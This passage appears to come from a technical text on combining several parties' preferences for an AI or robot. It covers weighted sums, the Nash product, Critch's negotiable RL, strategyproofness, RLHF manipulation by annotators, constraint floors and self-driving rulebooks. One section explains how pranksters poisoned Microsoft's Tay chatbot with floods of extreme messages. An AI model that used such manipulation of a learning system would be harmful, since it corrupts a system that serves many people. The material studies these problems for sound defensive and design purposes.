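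The Nash product depends on its zero point too. Here the zero point is each party's worst run, but it could equally be the outcome with no robot. If having no robot is 6 points worse for each party than its worst run, everyone's utilities go up by 6. B's product is then 14 × 6 × 16, or 1,344, just above D's 1,331. The lower the zero point, the more closely the Nash product behaves like a sum. Caradonna and Raines show that the two are closely related, since maximising a product is the same as maximising a sum of logarithms. For preferences over lotteries, they find that Harsanyi's sum, 0-to-1 stretching and the Nash product all add up comparable utilities and differ only in the unit.

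### One journey and a thousand

It seems odd for a robot to choose the detour if every party prefers the even lottery. On any single evening, though, the lottery leaves someone with nothing.

A maximin robot therefore has to score the worst-off party's position either after the draw or before it. If it scores finished runs, it gives D a 5 and every other run a 0, so it takes the detour even though all three parties would have preferred the draw, which breaks Harsanyi's third premise. If it scores the parties' prospects before the draw, it chooses the lottery over D, yet it scores each of the three runs the lottery might produce below D, which breaks the second premise. Harsanyi's theorem implies that any rule other than a weighted sum breaks at least one of his premises.

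Over a thousand deliveries, the gamble mostly averages out. A robot that chooses A, B and C a third of the time each gives the designer and the residents close to 5.33 and 5.67 points per delivery, compared with 5 each from a thousand detours. Adjusting the proportions to 32% A, 31% B and 37% C gives every party an average of 5.66, the highest level that all three can reach together. The mix that maximises the Nash product is 23% A, 39% B and 38% C, which gives averages of 5.43, 5.18 and 6.55.

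This works for the company and the residents because they are there every evening, but most customers are not. Someone who orders once and gets the slow run has a cold dinner, and other customers' hot dinners don't make up for it. Treating "the end user" as one party hides this, so the detour has a stronger case for occasional customers than the averages suggest.

To alternate between routes on purpose, a robot also needs a state that includes how each party has fared so far. If its reward for each delivery is the utility of the worst-off party, it gets 5 points for each detour and nothing for any other route, so it makes a thousand detours. A robot that maximizes an equal-weight sum needs no such record, because it takes the cycle lane every time. Over a thousand deliveries it earns 18,000 points, compared with 17,000 for the even rotation, but the designer's share is 0.

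### The fairness objection

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's second premise. Suppose the robot can use either of two equally convenient streets and would disturb the residents of each equally. An equal-weight sum gives the same score to always using the first street, always using the second and tossing a coin every night, because the toss's score is the average of two equal scores. Yet many people think the coin toss is better, since it gives both streets a fair chance.

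The usual reply is that the outcomes should be described more fully. Being disturbed after a fair draw is different from being disturbed because the company always sends the robot down your street. If residents resent being singled out, their utilities should include that resentment, and the sum will then be higher for the draw.

This reply saves the theorem but has two drawbacks. The robot has to keep track of how it made a decision, as well as where it went. And if we can add fairness to the outcomes whenever a sum gives an unwelcome answer, the independence condition no longer rules out much. Some economists would rather drop the second premise and let the combined ranking prefer a random draw to any of its possible results. For a delivery company the practical difference is small, since it would vary the route under either approach. With the fuller description, someone at least has to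 ask the residents whether they care.

### Adding limits on harm

A designer who is happy to add up the parties' utilities may still not want the result to leave one party with nothing. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* how to limit such harm when each person's utility is linear, meaning a weighted sum of an option's features.

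In their setting, a model repeatedly chooses between two options. Let $\alpha$ be the difference between the features of the first option and those of the second, and let $\theta_n$ hold person $n$'s weights on those features. Person $n$ then gains $\theta_n\cdot\alpha$ if the model chooses the first option rather than the second. The model has weights of its own, $\theta$, and picks the first option with probability $\sigma(\theta\cdot\alpha)$, the Bradley–Terry formula again. Wojtowicz and colleagues define the model's impact as

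$$\psi(\theta) = E\Big[\alpha\,\big(\sigma(\theta\cdot\alpha)-\tfrac12\big)\Big],$$

where the average runs over the choices that the model will face in use. Compared with a model that tosses a coin every time, person $n$'s average gain is simply $\theta_n\cdot\psi$. The impact therefore has one number per feature, and those few numbers determine how well everyone does.

The paper's main theorem shows that the possible impacts form a convex set, so any mixture of two possible impacts is also possible. Every impact inside the set corresponds to essentially one model. Working with impacts makes the problem much simpler because people's welfare is a linear function of the impact but a nonlinear function of the model's weights. A rule such as "person $n$ must do no worse than under coin tossing" becomes the linear constraint $\theta_n\cdot\psi \ge 0$, and standard linear programming can then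 find the best impact that satisfies it.

Lotteries over the four delivery runs have the same structure, so we can work an example by hand. Suppose the company wants the highest equal-weight sum but requires every party to average at least 4 points. The cycle lane (B) alone totals 18 but gives the designer 0. Each percentage point of probability moved from B to C lowers the total by 0.01 and raises the designer's average by 0.1. The best lottery is therefore 60% B and 40% C, which averages 4.8 for the customer, 4 for the designer and 8.8 for the residents, for a total of 17.6.

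Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a limit of this kind always has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people it protects. Here the designer's weight rises from 1 to 1.1, the weight at which B and C tie. If the company keeps raising the minimum, it eventually reaches 5.66 for everyone, which gives the maximin mix.

The same framework gives a new description of ordinary reward training on pooled answers, as a kind of compromise through randomness. If the training questions resemble the choices the model later faces, the trained model affects people exactly as if it answered each question by picking an annotator at random and copying that person's choice.

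The researchers tested the framework on four sets of real choices. In one, people decided which of two patients should get a kidney. In another, 19 people involved with a food charity each made 45 choices about which recipient should get a donation. In the third, 2,387 people compared chatbot answers. The fourth came from Moral Machine, a website where people decide whom a self-driving car should spare in trolley problems. For each set, the researchers estimated everyone's weights and calculated the model with the highest total welfare. They compared it with a random dictatorship, which decides as a randomly drawn person would and gives nobody a reason to misreport.

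| Choices | Average gap between majority and minority | Welfare gain lost by random dictatorship | Choices the linear model predicted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kidneys | 66 points | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Chatbot answers | 60 points | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Food donations | 52 points | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41 points | 41.8% | 60.1% |

A gap of 66 points corresponds to a split of 83% to 17%. The more people agreed, the less it mattered whose wishes the model followed. The losses are shares of the improvement over coin tossing, so they can look large even when the options are fairly similar. In the delivery example, picking one of the four runs at random gives an average total of 16.5. B improves on this by 1.5 points and the even lottery by 0.5, so random dictatorship loses two-thirds of the gain. The loss is this large because the three parties want very different things. In theory it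 can get arbitrarily close to 100%, for example when a few people care intensely about something and nearly everyone else mildly prefers the opposite.

In the chatbot data, maximizing total welfare left some people worse off than coin tossing would have, as did pooled training and random dictatorship. Guaranteeing each person a minimum level of welfare removed the worst results but lowered the average, and a higher minimum lowered it further. Most of that drop came from protecting a small number of people. Protecting someone with very unusual preferences made almost everyone else worse off, so a designer has to decide how much average welfare to give up for that protection.

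These results are calculated from recorded choices, and nobody deployed the resulting models. Their accuracy also depends on how well the preferences were estimated. In the trolley problems, the linear model predicted 60% of the choices not used to fit it, compared with 50% for guessing, so the 41.8% deserves little confidence. Allowing each feature to have a curved effect clearly improved predictions only for kidneys. Using the linear model when the curved one was true lost at most 4% of welfare in any of the four datasets.

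The scale problem also remains. Adding up preferences estimated this way gives people who answer carefully more influence than people who answer erratically, even if they have no more at stake.

### When the parties disagree about facts

So far the parties have wanted different things but agreed about how likely each outcome is. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) states Harsanyi's theorem for combining reward functions and notes that it fails if the parties use different probabilities. They often will; for example, a company that has watched its robots for years may expect more crashes than a customer who has never seen one.

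Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what replaces a fixed weighted sum in that case. The Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch considered two parties who jointly build a machine and know each other's beliefs, but continue to disagree. They want a Pareto-optimal policy, one that no other policy improves on for both of them, with each party judging by its own beliefs. He proved that such a policy must, at every step, maximise

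$$w_1\,P_1(\text{observations})\,E_1[u_1] + w_2\,P_2(\text{observations})\,E_2[u_2].$$

Here $E_1[u_1]$ is the first party's expected utility according to its own beliefs, and $P_1(\text{observations})$ is the probability that party assigned in advance to the machine's observations, given the machine's actions. Weight therefore shifts over time towards the party that predicted the observations better. If the two parties share beliefs, these probabilities cancel, leaving Harsanyi's fixed weights.

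In his example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. But if the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27, so both prefer this plan. No fixed weights on their utilities can produce it or any other plan that both like as much.

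The delivery robot can do the same with crashes. Suppose the customer expects a crash in 1 delivery out of 1,000, the designer expects 1 in 100, and they start with equal weights. The probability of 100 safe deliveries in a row is $0.999^{100}$, or 0.905, by the customer's estimate and $0.99^{100}$, or 0.366, by the designer's. Dividing each probability by their sum gives the customer a weight of 0.71 and the designer 0.29 after 100 safe deliveries. After 500, the customer's weight would be 0.99.

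A crash has the opposite effect. If the first delivery ends in a crash, the designer's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.91. If we leave out the residents and assume that the utilities in the table already reflect each party's view of the risk, the fast run beats the slow one by 8 points to 5 with equal weights. After the crash, the slow run wins by 9.1 to 6.4. If the crash came after 100 safe deliveries instead, the designer's weight would rise from 0.29 to 0.80, which is still enough to make the robot slow down.

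This policy puts more trust in the better forecaster's beliefs and also gives more weight to that party's wishes. For example, if the customer predicted crashes more accurately, the robot gives more weight to the customer's wish for hot dinners. Critch explains this as a way of settling bets. Each party gives up influence in the situations it considers unlikely in return for influence in the ones it expects, and both regard this as a good deal. A follow-up paper, *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), suggests that making the bets explicit could help negotiations, provided that the parties still honour the agreement once they know who has lost.

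In the cake example, one party always ends up with nothing, and the two utilities add up to 30, whereas an even split would have given 40. Each party expected 27 only because at least one of them was badly wrong. Greaves reports an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people have the final say over their tastes, but that their factual beliefs do not deserve the same deference. On this view, a shared preference that rests on contradictory forecasts is a poor reason for a robot to act. A company could then use the best available estimate of crash risk for all parties and go back to fixed weights. That seems the better approach for a robot on a public pavement, because the residents never agreed to a bet.

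Differences in patience can cause a similar drift even when the parties agree on the facts. If the customer values each minute 10% less than the one before and the designer only 1% less, then ten minutes into a delivery the customer's weight relative to the designer's has dropped to 39% of its initial value. The robot can reproduce this only if its state includes a clock.

Critch acknowledges that his theorem does not determine the starting weights. Even a policy that serves one party and ignores the other is Pareto-optimal, so the weights have to be chosen some other way, and each party needs to do at least as well as it would without an agreement. The theorem also assumes that the parties have finished learning from each other. But the designer has logs from thousands of deliveries, and a sensible customer would want to see them before betting. If the customer relied on a guess, the designer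 would usually predict the robot's observations better, including ones unrelated to safety, such as how often it rains. The best-informed party would gradually gain control, and a party that understood this would have a reason to misstate its beliefs as well as its wishes.

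## Misreported preferences and how to discourage them

The delivery-robot table lists the parties' true preferences, but the robot sees only what they report. A party that knows the formula can work out which report serves it best. With equal weights, the cycle lane (B) wins with 18 points, and the designer gets 0. If the designer reports 10 for the fast run (A) instead of its true score of 6, A's total rises from 16 to 20 and the robot chooses A. Measured by true scores, the designer gains 6 points and the customer gains 2, while the residents drop from 10 to 0.

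Any report above 8 would work. The designer can't get its favourite, the slow run (C), this way, because it already gives C the maximum and B the minimum. Without a ceiling on the scale, it could report 12 for C and make C the outright winner. No other party can gain by lying if everyone else is honest. The residents already get their best run. The customer can't make A beat C, which leads 17 to 16, because it already reports the widest possible gap between them.

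One lie can provoke another. Suppose the designer reports 9 for A, which puts A in the lead with 19 points. A is worth 0 to the residents, but they can make C win with 20 by raising their report for it from 7 to 10. The residents then get 7 points and the honest customer gets 0. The designer gets 10, because its lie about A led the residents to push through its favourite run, C.

Other formulas have the same weakness. Maximin happens to be safe with these numbers, because every run that one party prefers to the detour (D) is worth 0 to another party. But if the residents valued A at 3 instead of 0, the customer could report 2 for the detour instead of 5. A's lowest reported value would then be higher than the detour's, so the robot would choose A.

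### Gibbard's theorem

A rule is strategyproof if no party can gain by misreporting. While Arrow's theorem limits rules even when rankings are honest, a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard limits how rules can deal with dishonesty. It covers any procedure in which each party chooses from a finite list of reports and the procedure then picks an option, possibly using chance. In *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, Gibbard (1978) calls a procedure straightforward if every party, whatever it wants, has a report that is best no matter what the others do. He proved that every straightforward procedure amounts to a lottery over rules under which either only one party can affect the outcome or only two options, fixed in advance, can win.

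The delivery example illustrates both exceptions. If the customer alone decides, the customer has no reason to lie, but the residents have no influence. If the company allows only A and D and holds a majority vote, the robot can never use the cycle lane, but everyone votes honestly because voting against the run you prefer can only help the other one.

An earlier theorem in Gibbard (1977), *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, shows that if a strategyproof rule uses only rankings and never picks an option when another is better for everyone, it must choose a party at random and give that party its favourite. Such a rule can miss an outcome that every party prefers. Suppose the detour were worth 9 to every party. All three would rather have the detour for certain than an equal chance of A, B or C, but the rule would never select it because it is nobody's favourite. A strategyproof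 rule that never misses such an outcome has to let the same party decide every time.

The theorems assume that the parties could have any preferences. Some rules don't reward misreporting in the earlier dispute over top speed, where the customer wants 6 km/h, the designer 4 and the residents 3. If the robot averages the three, the customer can report 11 and bring the average to exactly 6. If it takes the median, reporting 11 leaves the result at 4. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) explains that averaging can reward people for misreporting and that the median does not. It also warns that medians on several connected questions may contradict one another, so the method suits a speed limit better than a whole delivery.

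### Several people teaching one robot

In the one-person assistance game, the person and the robot receive the same reward, so the person has an incentive to teach the robot well. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people. The robot tries to maximise the sum of their rewards, but each person cares only about their own, so each teaches partly to shift the robot's beliefs in their own favour. Gibbard's theorem then applies, with demonstrations as the reports and the robot's possible runs as the options.

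They study a common way of learning from demonstrations, in which the robot pools everyone's runs and finds the one reward function that makes them most probable. At the best fit, the robot's behaviour has the same average features as the pooled demonstrations. If $\phi(\tau_j)$ counts the features of person $j$'s run, such as metres driven on the pavement, and $\phi^*$ is what person $i$ would like the robot to do, then person $i$ should demonstrate a run as close as possible to

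$$\phi(\tau_i) = N\phi^* - \sum_{j\neq i}\phi(\tau_j),$$

where $N$ is the number of people.

Suppose a customer and a resident each steer the delivery robot once. The customer would like it to travel 60 metres on the pavement, and the resident 20. If both are honest, the robot learns to travel 40, the average. If the customer demonstrates 2 × 60 − 20 = 100 metres instead, the average is 60, as the customer wanted. If the street has only 80 metres of pavement, the customer demonstrates all 80 and gets an average of 50.

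Good lies are easy to compute when people report their preferences through demonstrations, although researchers on voting had hoped that the difficulty of computing them might protect a system in practice. A demonstration has to obey the rules of the world, since the robot can't jump from one street to another, but those rules are linear constraints on how often it visits each state and takes each action. Finding the best lie therefore means minimising a squared distance under linear constraints. Computers can solve this standard problem in polynomial time, which means the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. In a small grid world, Fickinger and colleagues found the best lie very quickly.

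The calculation assumes that the liar knows what everyone else demonstrated. Lying also doesn't always help. In the earlier *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) tested the same demonstrator with two different partners in a grid of 30 squares. An honest demonstration was best when the partner wanted something similar, but a misleading one did better when the partner cared only about a feature the demonstrator was indifferent to.

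### Tay

Fickinger and colleagues give the real example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. It learned to converse from the messages people sent it, and within 24 hours a group of pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues see this partly as a conflict between Tay's creators, who wanted it to imitate a normal person, and its users, who mainly wanted it to entertain them. The users also disagreed among themselves, because only some wanted offensive entertainment.

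The pranksters influenced Tay by sending extremely racist messages and by sending very many of them. The extreme messages work like the customer's 100 metres of pavement, since they pull the average further than a sincere example would. The number of messages works like the customers' extra comparisons in ordinary reward training, which outweigh the residents' even if every answer is honest. A rule against lying would address only how extreme the messages were, not how many there were. Tay is also an imperfect example of lying, since some of the pranksters may have got what they wanted.

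### Making people live with their demonstrations

Sending Tay a racist message cost the sender nothing. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that the problem would not have arisen if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such messages have consequences. Their remedy is to learn from situations in which people experience the results of what they demonstrate. A person then chooses a run $\tau_i$ to maximise

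$$\beta R_i(\tau_i) + E[R_i(\text{robot's run})],$$

where $\beta$ is the weight the person puts on their own demonstration relative to what the robot does later. This $\beta$ is a different quantity from the reliability of choices in earlier formulas.

They prove that if all rewards are whole numbers from 0 to $M$, an honest demonstration is always best when the weight $\beta$ is greater than $M$. A lie loses the demonstrator at least 1 point, which becomes more than $M$ when multiplied by $\beta$, and the robot's later run can't give back more than $M$. A smaller weight is enough when each person's best run beats their next best by a wider margin, because the bound is $M$ divided by the smallest such margin. In the delivery-robot table, $M$ is 10 and the smallest margin is the customer's 2 points between A and B, so a weight above 10/2 = 5 makes honesty the best choice for everyone who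 has to live through a demonstration.

Smaller weights also help discourage misreporting. Fickinger and colleagues consider three people voting on three options, where a tie leads to a random choice and each person's utilities add up to 1. Voting for your second choice instead of your first benefits you only if the other two votes are split between your second and third choices. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, with an average utility of 1/3, while the dishonest vote gets you your second choice. Lying therefore benefits you in this case if your second choice has a utility above 1/3, which is true of one third of all possible sets of utilities.

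Now suppose that voting for an option means living with it once, with $\beta = 1$. If your first and second choices are worth $u_1$ and $u_2$, honesty gives you $u_1 + 1/3$ and lying gives you $2u_2$. Someone with utilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 gets 0.83 from honesty and 0.80 from lying, so lying no longer helps them. The share of cases in which lying can help falls from one third to one ninth. The earlier paper by Fickinger and colleagues says the change removes one ninth of cases, but working through them supports the later figure, in which one ninth remain.

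For a delivery robot, though, a weight of 5 is hard to reach. The weight rises with the number of runs a person demonstrates and falls with the number the robot makes afterwards. A customer who expects 20 robot deliveries would have to steer the robot through more than 100 to reach a weight of 5. The bound covers the worst case, so a lower weight may often be enough, but in the grid world the strategic demonstrator had a reason to be honest only once $\beta$ passed about 100.

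The remedy also works mainly on end users. A passenger who accelerates hard to teach a car to hurry has to sit through the ride, which discourages exaggeration. Residents answer surveys instead of steering the robot, so they face no penalty for a false answer. An engineer can type a 10 into a spreadsheet without wrecking a robot, and in the delivery example the designer is the one who benefits from lying.

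### Voting on each choice, or drawing a party

Another approach is to use a rule that gives parties nothing to gain by lying. Wojtowicz and colleagues study such rules in the linear setting, where an impact vector summarizes a model's effects on everyone. Suppose the robot faces a series of separate two-way choices, such as whether to ring its bell at a corner or whether to wait for a pram. Each party votes on each choice, and the robot either follows the majority or picks an option with a probability equal to that option's share of the votes. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that any such voting rule is strategyproof if an extra vote for an option never makes it less likely and a unanimous vote always wins. A vote records only which side a party is on, so a party that feels strongly has no way to exaggerate.

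These rules avoid Gibbard's theorem because each choice has only two options and the parties' gains add up across choices. This no longer works when one choice affects which options come next. In the earlier sequence of votes, A against B and then the winner against C, honest voting leads to C and leaves the customer with 0. If the customer instead votes for B in the first round, B wins both rounds and the customer gets 8. Much of what a robot does has this form. For example, turning into the cycle lane determines which choices it faces next.

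The other rule is random dictatorship, which chooses one party at random. Wojtowicz and colleagues also used it as a benchmark in their tests. If the draw picks you, naming anything but your favourite can only hurt you, and otherwise it makes no difference. The odds need not be equal, but the designer must fix them before the reports come in.

If each party has equal odds, the lottery picks A, B or C with equal probability and averages 17 points per delivery, 1 fewer than a weighted sum of honest reports. If the designer misreports its preferences under the weighted sum, the robot takes A, whose true total is 16, so the lottery does better than a manipulated sum. Giving the residents half the odds and the other two parties a quarter each raises the lottery's average to 17.25, because the residents' favourite happens to have the highest total.

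Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a robot wouldn't have to hold an actual draw, because a single model whose answers are partly random can match the lottery's average effect on every party, either exactly or as closely as the designer likes. Ordinary pooled training produces such a model in cases where it already works like copying a random annotator, as long as people answer without mistakes and each person supplies the same share of answers to every question.

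The survey by An and Du warns that annotators have a reason to misreport their preferences once they understand the Borda count behind reward training. Whether misreporting helps them depends on how the robot uses the reward. If the robot picks between two options with the probability the model predicts, an honest answer always shifts that probability toward the option the annotator prefers. If it always takes the highest-scoring of several options, an annotator can gain by marking down a strong rival to their favorite. Planners usually look for the highest score, so the warning probably applies to most robots.

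### Learners that resist strategic answers

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that one person can mislead a learner that adds up people's estimated rewards. In one of their examples, with the features renamed here, one person cares only about speed and another only about quiet. The first of two runs scores 0.5 on each feature, and the second scores 0.75 on speed and 0 on quiet. With honest answers, the first run wins by 1 to 0.75. But the person who likes speed can answer as if they also disliked quiet as much as the other person likes it. The two weights on quiet then cancel, only speed counts, and the second run wins. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case a single strategic person can make the learned policy almost worthless.

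Strict strategyproofness can also greatly reduce welfare. A proof based on the voting theorems shows that, with $k$ people, any strategyproof learner can end up with as little as $1/k$ of the best achievable average welfare, however many answers it collects. For three parties that is a third, far worse than the 17 out of 18 in the delivery example.

They therefore propose a learner that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each person's weights separately, takes the median weight for each feature, and plans for the worst case within the remaining uncertainty. The most anyone can gain by lying shrinks as people answer more questions. The policy also approaches the best one as more people take part, provided each answers enough questions.

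The guarantee assumes that the robot can set every feature independently, as it could with speed and the volume of its bell. In the delivery example, the robot must instead choose one of four runs, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The medians of the three reports are 6 for A, 8 for B, 7 for C and 5 for D, so B wins. If the designer reports 10 for A, A's median becomes 10 and A wins, so the lie that worked with the sum also works with the median. The method also works best with many people, but a company that counts as one person among 500 residents would have almost no influence.

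Charging money can discourage lying even by a party that never rides in the robot. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) estimates each party's costs from its comparisons, then uses the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism to charge each party for the loss its report causes the others. In the delivery example, the customer and the residents together get 18 points from B but only 10 from A. If the designer's false report switches the robot to A, the designer owes 8 points' worth of money for a run it values at 6. An honest designer owes nothing, so lying leaves it 2 points worse off.

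But the same formula also charges honest parties. For the cycle lane, the customer would owe 7 points. The residents would owe 8, because without them the other two would have had 16 points from A instead of 8 from B. Many people would object to paying to keep a fast robot off their own pavement. The scheme also needs an exchange rate between points and money. It is better suited to the local electricity market that Landolt and colleagues simulated, where households adjust their energy use and payments are normal. They prove that the possible gain from lying is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so asking four times as many roughly halves it.

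When a report is a forecast, a learner can check it later. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) describes a platform where workers estimate how likely an event is, such as congestion on a road, and their answers are compared with later sensor data. The platform then reduces each worker's weight in proportion to the squared error. A worker who thinks congestion is 60% likely expects a squared error of 0.24 after reporting 60% and 0.28 after reporting 80%, so the worker expects to keep more weight by reporting honestly. A different penalty can reward misreporting. If the platform gave full weight to reports within 0.2 of the outcome, half weight to those within 0.5, and none to the rest, the same worker would double the expected weight by reporting 80%.

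Some of what the designer reports could be tested this way. For example, repair logs would show whether traffic in the cycle lane wrecks robots as often as the designer claims. But no sensor can measure how much the residents really dislike a fast robot. Hao and Duan also assume that workers want weight or payment for its own sake, whereas a company that cares about this month's routes might accept less influence later.

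### Who writes the rule

In all these models, the combining rule is given and the question is whether the parties will report honestly. In practice the designer usually writes the rule, so it has no need to lie. Even if everyone reports the truth, the designer can get the slow run by raising its own weight above 1.1. That run is worth 10 to the designer, compared with the 6 it would have gained from a false report. Under random choice, the designer could raise its own odds instead. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that such settings concentrate power in whoever chooses them, but leave open who that should be.

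*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) shows that a process can remove the incentive to lie without sharing power equally. In its model, the owner of an AI system repeatedly selects which of the system's outputs to train on, and the public then selects among the new version's outputs. The paper proves that neither side can gain by misrepresenting its preferences. Yet if the two sides' favourites don't overlap, only the owner's survive in the long run, and the public merely chooses among them. This agrees with Gibbard's theorem, since a party that decides alone has no reason to lie. In the delivery example the designer has a single favourite, C, so the public would have nothing left to choose. Everyone's answers would be truthful, so auditing them would not reveal this imbalance. Somebody outside the company would also have to inspect the weights, the odds and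 the list of options.

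## Ranking the parties and setting floors

A company can avoid choosing weights by ranking the parties instead. Under a strict order of priority, the robot finds the runs that the first party likes best and uses the second party's preferences only to break ties among them. The third party's preferences matter only if ties remain. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

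In the delivery example, each party has a single favourite, so only the top-ranked party influences the choice. The robot takes the fast run (A) if the user is ranked first, the cycle lane (B) if society is, and the slow run (C) if the designer is.

A priority order does not require converting a customer's points into a resident's, and the party at the top has no reason to lie about its preferences. But it treats the smallest gain for that party as worth any loss to everyone below. Suppose the residents come first, and they now value the slow run at 10 and the cycle lane at 9.99. The robot takes the slow run, which gains the residents 0.01 points and loses the customer 8.

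### Minimum levels

A floor guarantees a party only a minimum. The robot discards every run that gives a protected party less than its minimum, then carries out the remaining run that the user likes best.

| Floors | Runs left | Run the robot takes | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---:|
| None | A, B, C, D | A | 10 |
| Society 5 | B, C, D | B | 8 |
| Society 5, designer 5 | C, D | D | 5 |
| Society 5, designer 6 | C | C | 0 |
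| Society 8, designer 8 | None | ? | ? |

With both floors at 5, the robot takes the detour (D), which it could not choose by maximizing any weighted sum of the utilities. Floors don't require comparing points across parties either, since each floor uses one party's own scale.

Small changes in a floor can have large effects, though. Raising the designer's floor from 5 to 6 rules out the detour, and the user's score drops from 5 to 0. A protected party can also gain by understating how much an option is worth to it. If the designer reports that the detour is worth only 4 to it, the slow run is the only option that meets both floors of 5, and the designer gets its favourite. A floor on something measurable, such as the robot's speed within a metre of a pedestrian, is harder to manipulate.

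### Floors that hold only on average

Engineers often write floors into what they call a constrained decision problem:

$$\max_\pi\; J_{\text{user}}(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{\text{designer}}(\pi)\ge 5,\quad J_{\text{society}}(\pi)\ge 5.$$

Each $J$ is a party's average utility per delivery, so the robot can meet the floors even if some deliveries fall below them, as long as others make up the difference. The best mix is about 43% A, 33% B and 24% C. It gives the designer and society exactly 5 points on average and raises the user's average from the detour's 5 points to 6.9.

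A floor on the average score might suit the company, which pays for all the repairs and can set a cheap week against an expensive one, but it is a bad way to protect pedestrians. On 43% of deliveries the robot drives past them in the way the residents like least, and the average looks acceptable only because the cycle-lane runs score 10. A safe run on Tuesday does not help someone the robot knocked over on Monday. If each run must be safe, the floor has to apply to each run. No run is certain to be harmless, so in practice this means capping the probability of harm on every run. Some driving planners use a maximum acceptable risk of this kind.

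### The weight behind a floor

As Wojtowicz and colleagues proved, a floor on an average has the same effect as extra weight for the party it protects. Take a single floor of $f$ for society and leave the designer out. The standard way to solve the problem is to maximise

$$J_{\text{user}}(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(J_{\text{society}}(\pi) - f\big),$$

where the number $\lambda$, the multiplier, is a weight on society's utility. Nobody chooses $\lambda$ directly. The learning program raises it while society is below its floor and lowers it while society is above.

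Suppose the floor $f$ is 5 and the weight on society, $\lambda$, starts at 0. The program adds 0.15 to $\lambda$ after each run that gives society 0 and subtracts 0.15 after each run that gives it 10. The robot first takes the fast run, which scores 10 against 8 for the cycle lane. At 0.15 the cycle lane scores 8 + 1.5 = 9.5, so the robot takes the fast run again. At 0.30 the cycle lane scores 11, so the robot takes it and $\lambda$ falls back to 0.15. From then on the robot alternates between the two, and the user averages 9 points and society 5. Two runs fell below the floor before the robot tried the cycle lane, which is one reason not to train it this way among real pedestrians.

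The two runs tie at $\lambda = 0.2$, which is also how much the user's average falls for each point added to the floor. Raising the floor from 5 to 6 reduces the share of fast runs in the best mix from 50% to 40%, and the user's average falls from 9 to 8.8.

With floors of 5 for both the designer and society, the multipliers are about 1.05 and 0.83. At those weights, A, B and C all score 16.3 and the detour scores 14.4. A company that sets both floors at 5 therefore accepts that a designer's point is worth about 1.05 of the user's and a resident's point about 0.83. Setting the floors is a value judgement, even though the company would probably never have written those weights down and 5 looks neutral because it is half of 10.

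When a floor applies to every run separately, there may be no such weights, as in the detour example. Someone still has to justify the floor's level, and can start by reporting how much it lowers the other parties' scores. In this example, the two floors together lower the user's score by 5 points.

### Rulebooks for self-driving cars

Floors can conflict, as in the last row of the table, where no run gives both society and the designer 8 points. The robot then needs a rule for which floor to break and by how much.

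*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, used to rank rules. Each rule gives every possible outcome a score for how badly it breaks the rule, with 0 for full compliance. A rulebook is a set of these rules, some ranked above others. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ breaks more badly, there is a higher-ranking rule that $y$ breaks more badly.

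In one of their examples, an obstacle blocks part of the lane and the car has four possible paths:

| Path | Blocked | Leaves the lane | Passes too close | Length |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| a: straight on | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b: past the obstacle, inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | second |
| c: past the obstacle, over the line | 0 | 1 | 0 | third |
| d: a longer version of c | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

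Avoiding a blocked path ranks highest and keeping the path short ranks lowest. Staying in the lane and keeping clear of the obstacle are in between, and the rulebook doesn't rank these two against each other. Path a is blocked, so b, c and d all beat it, even though b is longer and c and d leave the lane. Path c beats d because it is shorter and otherwise equal. Path b passes too close to the obstacle and c leaves the lane, and no higher rule separates them, so the rulebook allows either. If the company now ranks lane-keeping above clearance, the order becomes b, c, d, a. If it ranks clearance higher, the order is c, d, b, a.

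Censi and colleagues leave such gaps on purpose. They prove that ranking two unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank, or adding a new rule at the bottom never reverses a strict preference already in the rulebook. A regulator could therefore publish a short rulebook and let manufacturers complete it without undoing any of the regulator's choices. They also think that regulators, not engineers, should set safety and liability priorities after public debate.

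The way a rule measures violations matters as much as the rule's rank. If a 45 km/h speed limit scores 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise, a car that has to exceed the limit slightly gets the same score if it exceeds it by a lot. Censi and colleagues suggest counting the seconds above the limit, or multiplying those seconds by the highest excess in km/h. The two measures can rank violations differently. Ten seconds peaking at 50 km/h score 10 on the first measure and 50 on the second, while four seconds peaking at 65 km/h score 4 and 80.

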